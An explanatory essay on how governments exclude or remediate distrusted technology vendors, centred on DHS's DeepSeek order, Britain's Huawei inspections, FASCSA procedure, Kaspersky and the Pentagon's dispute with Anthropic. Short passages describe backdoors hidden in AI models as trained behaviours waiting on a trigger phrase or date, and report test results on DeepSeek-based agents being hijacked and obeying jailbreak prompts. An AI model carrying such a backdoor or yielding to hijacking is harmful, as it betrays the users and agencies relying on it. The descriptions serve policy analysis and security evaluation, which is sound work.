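# Exclusion versus remediation: how states treat AI vendors they do not trust

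## What makes a state distrust an AI vendor, and its two responses

A government that depends on technology from a supplier it distrusts can shut the supplier out, or let it stay on condition that it fixes its faults under supervision. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shut out DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in the summer of 2026, when it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products. Agencies also had to remove existing DeepSeek products from their systems or ask for an exception, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Britain at first let Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone-network equipment, stay. From November 2010, a centre in Oxfordshire, which Huawei owned and British officials supervised, searched the company's products for security flaws. More than ten years later, Britain gave network operators until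 the end of 2027 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

An untrusted vendor is one whose products a state believes could harm the state, because of who owns the vendor, how it has behaved, how well it builds its products or what terms it sets. Exclusion is a legal order or rule that bars the vendor's products from a market, from government purchasing or from particular systems. In US federal purchasing, an exclusion order stops agencies and their contractors from buying the products, and a removal order makes agencies take out those they already have (Mayer Brown, 2026). Remediation lets a vendor keep selling on condition that it fixes stated faults under outside supervision. In the United States, the conditions are often set out in a mitigation agreement, a binding contract in which a company accepts security duties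 in return for the government's permission.

Few real decisions are purely exclusion or purely remediation, and many bans are partial. The DHS order binds civilian agencies but leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Congress dealt with the intelligence agencies' systems in a separate provision, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. The purchasing rules that DHS applies ban the video app TikTok from government and contractor technology, but not from the general public's phones.

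Britain went further and divided up the network. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC 2020), Britain's technical authority on cyber security, advised operators to keep "high risk vendors" out of the core functions, which run a network and authenticate its users. In the outer network that connects phones and homes, operators could use such a vendor for at most 35% of the equipment or traffic, and not near certain sites significant to national security. They could use it only if the vendor had a risk mitigation strategy that the NCSC had designed and oversaw. The advice therefore excluded Huawei from some functions and put it under remediation in others.

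Conditional approval is less restrictive than a ban. A US rule on internet-connected cars would in principle bar Volvo, because the Chinese company Geely owns it. In the essay *Beyond Bans*, Gertz and Sherman (2025), two American analysts of technology and national security, expected Volvo to seek a "Specific Authorization" that would require mitigation measures. A forced sale leaves the product on the market but changes its owner. Washington repeatedly threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it to non-Chinese buyers, but Gertz and Sherman noted that it had not followed through by June 2025.

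### What an AI vendor supplies

A telephone equipment vendor ships a box and then sends software to it. An AI vendor may supply any of three different things, and which one it supplies determines who sees the customer's data and who can change the product after the sale.

A hosted service is an AI model that runs on the vendor's or a cloud provider's computers and that customers reach over the internet. The host receives every prompt and can replace or alter the model at any time, and the customer may not notice. Much of the American case against DeepSeek concerns its hosted service. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wrote that DeepSeek collects users' personal information, that it stores data on servers in China, and that prompts could carry sensitive data to the Chinese government (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*).

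Anyone can download and run the weights, or trained numerical parameters, of an open-weight model. An agency that runs the weights on its own machines keeps its prompts there, and the model stays the same until somebody installs a different version. The vendor cannot spy through a hosted service, but it also cannot fix flaws remotely, and no order can recall the copies already in circulation. DeepSeek offers both a hosted service and open weights, and their risks are quite different. A cloud company may also run DeepSeek's weights for its own customers, and it then receives the prompts and decides when to change the model.

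Some companies build their products on another company's model. In Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic*, May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, described how American start-ups have been adapting cheaper Chinese open models. The customer sees only the start-up's brand. The start-up controls updates if it runs the weights itself, but the original developer controls them if the start-up's software calls the developer's hosted service. DHS's order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an agency can comply only if it knows which models its software suppliers used.

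Control of updates matters because an update can add a backdoor to a product that has already passed inspection. A backdoor is a hidden means of access or control that someone has deliberately put into a product. In ordinary software it is a piece of code, while in an AI model it can be a trained behavior that lies dormant until a certain phrase or date appears in a prompt. A vulnerability is an unintended flaw, though an attacker can use either. Gertz and Sherman rest part of their case against Huawei on the risk from updates, arguing that because 5G networks depend heavily on software, a single update could introduce malicious code long after the screening. An open-weight model carries this risk only when someone downloads a new version, but a backdoor already in the file would stay there until someone found it.

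The DHS order warned that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to Bot Mutiny, but it did not assert that anyone had found any in them. The firmer evidence it cited was open-source research that found several critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is a separate product from the model.

### Four grounds of distrust

The NCSC has published its criteria for deciding that a vendor is high risk. Some, such as the vendor's share of the national network, measure how much damage a bad vendor could do. The rest, together with the American cases, give four reasons for distrust: the government that can compel the vendor, the vendor's past conduct, its engineering competence, and its terms of sale. A vendor can do much more about some of these than others.

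Of the reasons a state may distrust a vendor, the vendor can do least about its home government. The NCSC asked how much influence a vendor's home state has over it, whether that state has an offensive cyber capability it might use against Britain, and whether its domestic law allows outside direction of the vendor that conflicts with British law. Huawei met these criteria because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 could oblige it to act against British interests. DHS reasoned similarly about DeepSeek, citing the wide authority that Chinese law gives intelligence agencies over private companies' infrastructure. The Chinese foreign ministry objected to what it called "overstretching the concept of national security". Neither argument depends on the company having done anything wrong, so a vendor cannot rebut them by behaving well. It can reduce its exposure, for instance by moving its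 servers abroad, but only a sale takes it out of its home government's reach. The ultimatum to ByteDance over TikTok followed this reasoning.

A state's treatment of a vendor sometimes depends on who else is in the market. While Huawei was selling under inspection, the NCSC judged that it could not mitigate the risks of using ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, in Britain's existing networks. Computer Weekly quoted the NCSC as explaining that mitigation depends in significant part on having equipment from other vendors in the network. The NCSC later advised that no operator should use more than one high-risk vendor in any given network. On that reasoning, ZTE could have been excluded even if it had matched Huawei in every respect.

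A vendor can repair a record of bad conduct only partly and slowly. It can stop, disclose what it did and let outsiders check, but it cannot undo the act, and the state decides when the record is good enough. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from leading American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The DHS order came earlier and does not cite the accusation. States also consider how a vendor behaves under supervision. The NCSC's reasons for still treating Huawei as high risk included an official finding that the company had made "no material progress" on the faults inspectors had reported the year before.

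Of the grounds for distrust, poor engineering is the one a vendor can fix through its own work. The NCSC called Huawei's security and engineering quality low and its processes opaque. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board annual report 2020* (2020) described "serious and systematic defects", but added that the NCSC did not believe they resulted from Chinese state interference. The defects came from careless programming and could be fixed, but any hostile state that learned of them first could have exploited them.

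American testers have found comparable weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published its results in September 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. GovConExec, a trade publication, reported that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those running on American models to fall under an attacker's control. The hijacked agents often sent phishing emails or leaked passwords in the test environment. It also reported that, when given "jailbreak" prompts worded to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of malicious requests and the American models with 8%.

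CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Its results therefore apply to the models wherever anyone runs them, but not to how DeepSeek's own servers handle data. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the success of American suppliers, and the models it tested are older than the one DeepSeek released in April 2026. Still, the faults are measurable, and DeepSeek could train later models to do better on the same tests.

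A state can distrust a vendor over contract terms even when the vendor is domestic and its engineering is good. In early 2026, in a dispute over the terms for military use of Anthropic's Claude models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to label the American AI company a supply-chain risk. The label is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. A government can reasonably object that a supplier with a say over military uses makes the armed forces dependent on its consent. The supplier can reply that it knows the product's dangers and that its limits exist to prevent harm. Anthropic has argued in court that the designation is illegal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. Of the four grounds for distrust, a disagreement over terms is in principle the quickest to resolve, since the two sides need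 only agree, but when the disputed term is a safety limit, they could agree by dropping it.

A state's reason for distrusting a vendor does not determine how severely it acts. Axios observed in March 2026 that the Pentagon was moving against Anthropic while DeepSeek, whose servers are under Chinese law, had no supply-chain designation. The Navy and the Pentagon had already banned their own staff from using DeepSeek, but a designation goes further because it also puts pressure on government contractors to drop the vendor. DHS narrowed this difference in treatment later in the year.

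States also combine grounds for distrust. DHS cited Chinese law, server locations, data collection and flaws in DeepSeek's app, and Johnson noted that some of the department's privacy concerns could apply equally to American models. DeepSeek could fix the app and collect less data, but the objection based on Chinese law would remain.

### When a ban is the right choice

Gertz and Sherman accept that a ban is logical when the security risk is high, other measures can hardly reduce it, and the ban does limited damage, for example to American firms' ability to compete or to citizens' access to online services. They think Huawei's exclusion from American telephone networks met all three conditions, because its equipment was throughout the networks, a later update could defeat any earlier check, and the damage was fairly small, or would have been with better diplomacy.

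British officials saw the same danger in Huawei but for years disagreed about the second condition, whether anyone could check the product. They thought that inspection and limits on where operators could use the equipment made the risk manageable. In July 2020 they abandoned that position for new 5G equipment. American sanctions were forcing Huawei to redesign its products with unfamiliar tools, so the NCSC could no longer offer sufficient assurance, meaning justified confidence, based on inspection, that a product does what it should and nothing harmful.

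Under these conditions, the case for banning DeepSeek depends on how it is supplied. The hosted service looks like a clear case for a ban in government offices. It sends data to China, an agency can do little about the data once it has arrived, and a ban disrupts little when some departments had already blocked DeepSeek on their own initiative and agencies can request exceptions for mission-critical work. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers as early as February 2025. An open-weight copy on an agency's own machine is harder to judge. The concern about data in transit no longer applies, but something could be hidden in the weights, and the model has a known weakness against attackers. Whether a ban is right then depends on how well anyone can inspect a model.

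*Beyond Bans* argues more broadly that policy debate keeps shrinking to a choice between banning a technology and doing nothing, and that this leaves the public exposed because officials who find a ban too costly have no smaller measure ready. Bans also do not scale. A single Commerce Department programme could in theory cover everything from AI models to smart refrigerators, but its staff could not enforce bans on all of them. Chinese companies hold about 75% of the American consumer drone market, which makes a full ban impractical. A ban can also push an adversary towards other ways of collecting data, and sweeping bans make allies less willing to follow.

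They also find many of the alternatives inadequate or incomplete. One long-standing proposal for TikTok was to have a trusted American partner read ByteDance's source code. Experts agree, they write, that outsiders would find it next to impossible to spot malicious code among millions of lines, especially when apps are updated so often. Other measures address some dangers but not others. Federated learning trains a model on data that never leaves the user's device, so it might help if the worry is that Beijing will demand individuals' records from an app company. It would not stop a Chinese company from using Americans' data to train a powerful English-language model.

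Gertz and Sherman therefore want measures that work even if the vendor acts in bad faith, and that don't require costly continuing oversight from an overstretched bureaucracy. Britain's experience with Huawei suggests the second requirement is hard to meet. Huawei's presence there depended on permanent inspection by about 40 staff with high-level security clearance, and by 2020 their work supported only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. A measure that needs no continuing oversight would have to be built into the product or the way the customer runs it. In AI, running open weights on the customer's own computers is probably the closest option. It addresses the flow of data but doesn't show that the weights are safe.

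### Safety and security against a hostile state

An AI system is safe if it does not cause harm, whoever made it and whoever runs it. It is secure against a hostile state if a foreign government cannot use it to spy, sabotage or gain leverage. The two overlap because a sloppily built product is easier for a hostile state to attack, but a product can have one without the other. For example, a model could refuse every dangerous request and still send its users' prompts to a foreign intelligence service. A model from a friendly country could also give detailed help to a criminal.

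A state that judges vendors by whether it can trust them may give developers no reason to make their models safer. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models were far more likely than American ones to help with malicious requests, which is a safety failing. But the risks DHS listed in its order were data transfer, possible malware and vulnerabilities. If DeepSeek trained its next model to refuse nearly all malicious requests, it would remain excluded because the main objections would still stand. In the Anthropic dispute, Axios argued that Washington was penalising a leading company for its safety standards, while the government questioned whether the armed forces could rely on a supplier that set such limits. On either account, a stricter safety policy did not get the company better access.

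Britain's inspectors focused mostly on engineering quality, which a vendor can improve, and Huawei fixed most of the individual faults they had reported earlier. It had an incentive to do so because the fixes affected its permission to sell. The NCSC did not expect the ordinary market to create that incentive. In 2020 it wrote that the telecoms supply chain did not reward good security, and that this had led to poor industry practices.

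## How a state orders an exclusion

A government needs legal authority to exclude a vendor, whatever its reason for distrust. In US federal purchasing, this authority comes mainly from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) traces the Act to a 2017 directive in which DHS barred agencies from using products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Congress then set up a standing procedure for such cases and put a committee, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, in charge. The Federal Acquisition Security Council (2021) issued its final rules nearly three years after the Act passed, and the first order became public four years after that.

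### From referral to recommendation

A case can begin with any member of the Council or with a written request from the head of an agency. The Council can also act on a tip from a private company if it finds the information credible, according to eCFR's *General Regulations* (2021), the government's online text of the rules. An agency must pass on what it knows once it has a reasonable basis to conclude that a supplier poses a substantial risk. McCarter & English (2024), a law firm, notes that individuals may submit information too. A company could therefore report a competitor, and that competitor might never learn who reported it because informants can mark their submissions confidential.

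Twelve agencies and parts of agencies sit on the Council. They include the FBI, the National Security Agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An official from the White House budget office chairs it.

The members look for "supply chain risk", which the rules define as the risk that any person may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it, extract data or otherwise manipulate it to spy on or disrupt its use. "Any person" includes Americans as well as foreigners. The definition concerns deliberate acts, so careless engineering matters mainly because someone could exploit it.

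The rules then list factors for the Council to weigh, which are close to the British criteria for high-risk vendors. The factors include the product's access to data, where customers use it, the security of its components, and the vendor's ties to a foreign government. The Council may also consider the laws of any country where the vendor has its headquarters or does its development work.

Under the U.S. Code, officials may not exclude an otherwise qualified supplier solely because foreigners own it. This protection is limited because officials can usually cite another reason, such as a home-country law that compels companies to hand over data.

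If the Council decides to act, it writes a recommendation that identifies the supplier or product, sets the scope of the ban and summarises any risk assessment it reviewed or carried out. The Act does not require anyone to test the product. The Council must also explain why less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, a duty that became important in the litigation over Anthropic.

The Council may add a list of steps that the supplier could take to get the recommendation withdrawn. The exclusion procedure could turn into remediation at this point, but the supplier has no right to such a list. The Council offers one "where practicable", and no court can review its choice.

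The supplier then receives a notice with the Council's criteria and as much of the supporting information as national security and law enforcement allow. It has 30 days to reply, which is a short time to show that a complex product contains nothing harmful, and it cannot answer evidence that officials withhold. The Council must keep the notice confidential until an official has issued an order and told the supplier. Secrecy protects the supplier's reputation if the case goes no further, but customers meanwhile keep buying a product that the government may soon ban.

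### Who signs the order, and who must obey it

The Council can only recommend orders, which three officials have the power to issue. The Secretary of Homeland Security covers civilian agencies. The Secretary of Defense covers the Pentagon and most national security systems. The Director of National Intelligence covers the intelligence agencies and the systems that hold their most closely guarded material, known as sensitive compartmented information. One official may therefore ban a product that the other two still allow. If all three ban it, GSA helps remove it from government-wide contracts.

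The officials must review their orders at least once a year and may rescind them. Congress did not say what a supplier would have to prove to get an order rescinded.

The Director of National Intelligence issued the first published exclusion order, against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. It took effect on July 11, 2025 and has no end date, but the Director's office published it only on September 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The entry on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, gives no reasons and refers only to information that officials had given Acronis in its notice, as quoted in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*. Contractors had to drop the software without knowing whether the problem was in the code, the ownership or the handling of data.

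The order applied to intelligence agencies and to contracts involving their most secret systems. On the day it appeared, GSA told companies on its Schedules, the standing contracts that agencies across the government buy from, that the order would apply to them too. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, found nothing in the rules that explicitly stops an agency from adopting another's order. An official with authority over spy agencies can therefore influence what a civilian office buys.

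An interim rule released in October 2023 created a federal contract clause that makes contractors help enforce these orders. A contractor must check SAM.gov at least every three months. When it finds a new order, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has sold the product the order covers to the government or used it in performing a contract, and report what it finds. These duties apply even if the contract is older than the order. The ban itself binds the contractor only once a new or modified contract includes it, but an agency can end a contract based on what it learns.

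The rules do not make clear what counts as "use", and the National Law Review complained that this left contractors to speculate. A shipbuilder that installs Acronis on a navy computer clearly uses it, but it is less clear whether a shipbuilder does if only its payroll office backs up files with Acronis. A later rewrite of the purchasing rules moved and shortened the requirements, according to Treasury's *RFO Deviation Part 40*.

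A supplier has 60 days after officials notify it of an order to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The U.S. Code bars every other route, including the bid protests that losing bidders normally use to challenge contract awards. The judges work from the information that the official relied on. Covington's lawyers compare the process to ordinary review of agency decisions, in which judges ask whether an official acted lawfully and had adequate reasons, but do not decide for themselves whether the product is dangerous. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the court read the Act broadly when it backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic.

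### The DeepSeek order

DHS's order against DeepSeek, Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, shows much more of the procedure than the Acronis entry does, because the department printed the signed text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The order has a release date of July 24, 2026, and DHS published it on October 20.

Homeland Security Secretary Mullin said DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors". Besides the risks from Chinese servers, Chinese law and possible malware, he warned that the company may "fingerprint" people who create accounts, identifying their devices by technical traits. DHS argued that these details, combined with public data, could give Beijing useful intelligence on Americans or on government programmes.

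According to Bot Mutiny, the footnotes cite sources including DeepSeek's own privacy policy, a House select committee report and an analysis of the iPhone app by the security company NowSecure. An outsider can check and dispute such documents, which nobody can do with the Acronis entry. The evidence shows what could happen to data, but DHS did not report a confirmed breach, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026).

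The purchasing ban also covers DeepSeek's affiliates, lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies must remove what they already have "immediately", unless they ask for an exception. The order does not cover national security systems or compartmented intelligence systems, because those are the responsibility of other officials.

An agency that wanted to keep a DeepSeek product had to apply in writing within 60 days of the order being issued. It needed a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and had to describe any other safeguards it would use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides on each request. An exception could let a single office keep the product under controls despite the government-wide ban, but the office would carry out those controls, and DeepSeek would not have to fix anything.

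DHS "encouraged" agencies to monitor traffic entering and leaving their networks, keep fuller logs, tighten controls on outgoing data and flag unusual activity until removal is complete. These measures suit the hosted service, because a network team can see its traffic to outside servers. They would reveal less about a copy of the model running on an agency's own machine, which might send nothing out. An agency that took none of these steps would still comply, because DHS only encouraged them.

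The order covers only DeepSeek. Johnson noted that security officials also worry about other Chinese developers of open-weight models, including Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. An agency could replace DeepSeek with Qwen without violating the order.

### Three months out of sight

DHS filed its notice with the Federal Register 87 days after the order's listed release date of July 24. Counted from that date, the 60-day window for exceptions closed on September 22, four weeks before publication. Johnson dates Mullin's letter ordering the exclusion to June 26, in which case the window would have closed in August. The published documents do not explain why the dates differ.

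Agencies may well have received the order in July, since it binds them directly. If so, the delay mattered less to them than to others. A software company with DeepSeek somewhere inside its product could not prepare a replacement, or help its agency customer request an exception, if it did not know about the order. EconoTimes found nothing in the public documents to show whether any agency had applied for an exception. The order does not estimate the cost of removal, though it calls for a review within a year and annually after that.

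Brief secrecy can be defensible if officials think an intruder may already be inside a network, since announcing the removal could warn the intruder. But the Act requires confidentiality only until the order exists and the supplier knows of it. The Acronis order also appeared late, 69 days after it took effect, so the two best-known uses of this procedure have the same defect. The delay matters because a ban on government purchasing works largely through contractors, who cannot obey an order they have not seen.

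### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The removal duty also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase DHS did not define. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) called these products a major challenge to track. Even an agency with a perfect inventory of its software would struggle, because the phrase could describe very different relationships between a product and DeepSeek, only some of which carry the dangers DHS named.

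| How the product relates to DeepSeek | Does user data reach DeepSeek? | Could something hidden in DeepSeek's model carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| It sends prompts to DeepSeek's hosted service | Yes | Yes |
| It runs DeepSeek's weights on another company's computers | Not by design | Yes |
| It runs a modified version of those weights under a new name | Not by design | Probably |
| Its model learned from text that DeepSeek's model wrote | No | Possibly, in part |
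| Its programmers wrote code with DeepSeek's help | Only what the programmers typed | Only as flaws in the code |
| Its makers used DeepSeek's published training methods | No | No |

On a natural reading, the phrase covers the products in the first three rows. It is less clear whether it covers the fourth. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also released smaller models, made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's output. These carry DeepSeek's name but are built on other companies' weights. An American start-up could do the same without mentioning DeepSeek to its customers. If the phrase extended to the last two rows, it would cover a great deal of ordinary software, as well as models from companies that only read DeepSeek's papers. It is hard to believe DHS meant that, but "developed using" can be read that way.

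A contractor with a lot of federal business has reason to read the phrase broadly and remove any doubtful product, because an agency can end its contract. A small supplier may read it narrowly, or may not know what its own suppliers used. DHS could have avoided much of this inconsistency by defining the term by the risks it had listed, for example as any product that sends data to DeepSeek or runs weights derived from DeepSeek's. Such a rule would still depend on suppliers telling the truth about their models.

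### Congress names the vendor itself

Congress can bypass the Council and name a company in a statute. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to keep AI developed by DeepSeek, or by High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it, off its systems. It also bars contractors from using such AI to perform defence contracts. The department can grant waivers case by case, for purposes that include research, testing, counter-terrorism, counter-intelligence and mission-critical work. The waivers matter because the military has to be able to run a rival's model to understand it.

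A separate provision of the same act covers the intelligence agencies. According to ETO, the research group that runs the AGORA database, it bans the DeepSeek application and any successor. The Director of National Intelligence must write standards for removing the software, including from systems that contractors operate. The provision allows exceptions for national security and research, but these require steps to limit the risk.

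A statute is public from the first day, and its effective date is clear. But the vendor gets no notice and no 30 days to reply, and legislators don't have to show that they considered milder measures. A vendor that fixes every fault must still persuade Congress to change the law, whereas under FASCSA one official can lift an order.

Congress banned Kaspersky's products in the defence act for fiscal 2018. Kaspersky challenged the ban, arguing that the Constitution forbids Congress to punish a named person or company by legislation. The D.C. Circuit rejected its case in November 2018, accepting that Congress meant to protect government networks, not to punish the company. The ruling leaves Congress considerable room to name a supplier in law as long as it has a plausible security purpose.

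### Kaspersky and the ban on private sales

FASCSA and the defence acts govern what the government and its contractors use, but the Commerce Department can also stop private sales. An executive order of May 2019 gave it power to block transactions in information technology that a foreign adversary could exploit. In June 2024 it used that power to ban Kaspersky's antivirus and security software throughout the United States. Kaspersky could not take new American customers from July 20 or send updates to existing ones from September 29. Customers could legally keep the software, though antivirus programs soon become ineffective without updates.

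Kaspersky had spent years trying to show that outsiders could check its work. From 2018, starting in Zurich, it opened "transparency centres" where governments and business customers could examine its source code. It moved the processing of many customers' data from Russia to Switzerland and hired outside auditors. During the Commerce review it in effect asked for remediation by offering to let a trusted third party verify the security of its products. Commerce refused, and Kaspersky blamed the geopolitical climate and what it called theoretical concerns for the decision.

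The department concluded that only a complete ban would deal with the risk. Kaspersky was subject to Russian law, and its software had deep access to customers' computers, which antivirus software needs to find malicious files. Kaspersky could use that access to collect sensitive information, install malicious code or withhold an important update. Other companies also built Kaspersky's technology into their own branded products, so some customers might not know they had it.

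These reasons explain why the code-review centres did not help. A reviewer in Zurich can establish what a given version of the program does, but not what the company will send next week if Moscow orders it to send something else. An independent verifier who checked every update before release would come closer to answering the objection, but antivirus companies send updates many times a day to keep up with new threats, and a long check would defeat the purpose of the product.

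As Kaspersky left the American market in September 2024, its software removed itself from many customers' computers and installed a different antivirus program, UltraAV. Kaspersky had arranged the transfer so that customers would not lose protection and had emailed them about it, but some said they had never agreed to it. There was no sign of malice. Still, a Russian company had used an update to quickly and remotely replace a program with deep access to a large number of American computers, which is close to the power that Commerce was worried about.

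The Commerce Department's case against Kaspersky rested on the company's continuing access to its customers' machines. The same argument applies to a hosted AI model, which its owner can change at will, but it applies poorly to a downloaded one.

### Europe starts from the country

The European Union has long left these decisions to its member states. In January 2020 they agreed on a "toolbox" of measures for 5G networks, including restrictions on high-risk suppliers, but each government decided whether to apply them. By June 2023 only ten of the 27 had used such powers to restrict or exclude Huawei and ZTE.

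In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to make the restrictions binding as part of a revised Cybersecurity Act. The Commission would identify countries that pose a cyber security concern and then list high-risk suppliers tied to them. Mobile operators would have 36 months after the list is published to remove those suppliers' key components. The wider framework covers 18 critical sectors, including energy and transport, so it could eventually reach beyond telephone networks. The proposal will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

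The Commission's plan starts with a supplier's home country, while FASCSA forbids an order based on foreign ownership alone. A European supplier list would be easier to predict, because a company could tell from its home country whether it was at risk. But the company would have less reason to improve its product, since better engineering would not change where it is based. Three years for removal is more realistic than "immediately", at least for equipment on masts and rooftops.

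### Who pays for removal

The best American figures on cost come from the programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from telephone networks, known in the industry as "rip and replace". In 2020 Congress decided that smaller carriers, many of them rural, should remove the equipment and that the government should reimburse them. It provided $1.9 billion, but by early 2022 carriers had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, for about $5.6 billion.

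The FCC approved about $4.98 billion in costs, $3.08 billion more than Congress had provided, so it could pay carriers only about 40 cents of each approved dollar. Some carriers said they could not finish the work on those terms. Others kept Huawei equipment running while they waited, so the risk that had justified the programme remained. Congress closed the gap in December 2024, four years after it first provided money, by letting the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury and repay it from an auction of radio frequencies.

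The state underestimated the bill by more than half and ordered the removal before it had the money to pay for it, leaving small companies to cover the difference.

AI should usually be cheaper to remove than Huawei equipment, since it doesn't require work on masts. An office that uses DeepSeek through a website can stop in a day. A software company that built its product on DeepSeek's weights has to choose another model, rewrite its prompts, test everything again and perhaps pay more for each use. Someone first has to find out where the model is, a step with no close equivalent in the Huawei programme, because a carrier generally knows whose antennas it bought. DHS left these costs with the agencies, and contractors will probably add their share to the price of their next contracts.

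### Officials may choose not to act

A government can also decide against an exclusion if it expects the exclusion to harm its foreign relations. On June 16, 2026, Awesome Capital's blog post *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had declined to put DeepSeek on the Commerce Department's Entity List. More than 100 other firms that the government considered security risks had also been left off. Officials reportedly wanted to avoid friction with Beijing.

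Unlike a purchasing ban, the Entity List restricts what American companies may sell or send to a listed firm. Listing DeepSeek could make it harder for the company to obtain American chips and software, but it would not stop Americans from using its models. Listing would have made it harder for DeepSeek to build its next model, while the FASCSA order protects the government's own computers and costs DeepSeek little revenue.

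By Johnson's dating, Mullin ordered DeepSeek out of civilian agencies ten days after that report, but the public did not learn of the order until October. The government had judged the company too risky for its own offices, yet it let private businesses and individuals keep using its products and held back the measure that would have hurt the company most. Each choice is defensible on its own, since a state has more to protect in its own networks and may have good reasons to avoid a trade dispute. But for DeepSeek and the 100 other firms, the outcome depended partly on relations between Washington and Beijing, which a vendor cannot improve by fixing its product.

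## Must a state try lesser measures first? The Anthropic rulings

US law lets officials exclude a supplier without first trying a milder measure, but they must find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Two federal courts considered that requirement in 2026, after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. In August a judge in California ruled for the company, partly because she saw no sign that officials had considered anything milder. Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under a different law and accepted the government's reasons for a complete break.

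### Two laws with similar wording

Congress created the older power, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, in 2010 because it worried that a globalised computer industry had left military networks open to attack. The section lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used in intelligence work, military command or weapons. The risk must be that "an adversary" "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system.

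Besides making the written finding, the Secretary must tell committees of Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would be inadequate. The supplier gets no hearing beforehand. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin thought Congress probably omitted a hearing because it had hostile foreigners in mind, most of whom have no constitutional right to one.

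Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of FASCSA, but it lets the head of an agency decide for that agency's purchasing without the Council. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out its terms. The section uses the Council's definition of supply-chain risk, which is the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, for instance to "deny" its use. The agency head must make the same finding about less intrusive measures. The supplier is entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest justifies notifying it afterwards.

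Much of the litigation depended on those few words. An American company that openly refuses a contract term is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a system, but it is certainly a person, and it may be manipulating a product.

### From a contract dispute to a removal order

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself could pick a target and launch the strike.

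In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and officials asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a vendor should not add its own limits. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language.

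Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

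Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. That ban would have covered contractors' non-military work too, such as a shipbuilder's payroll.

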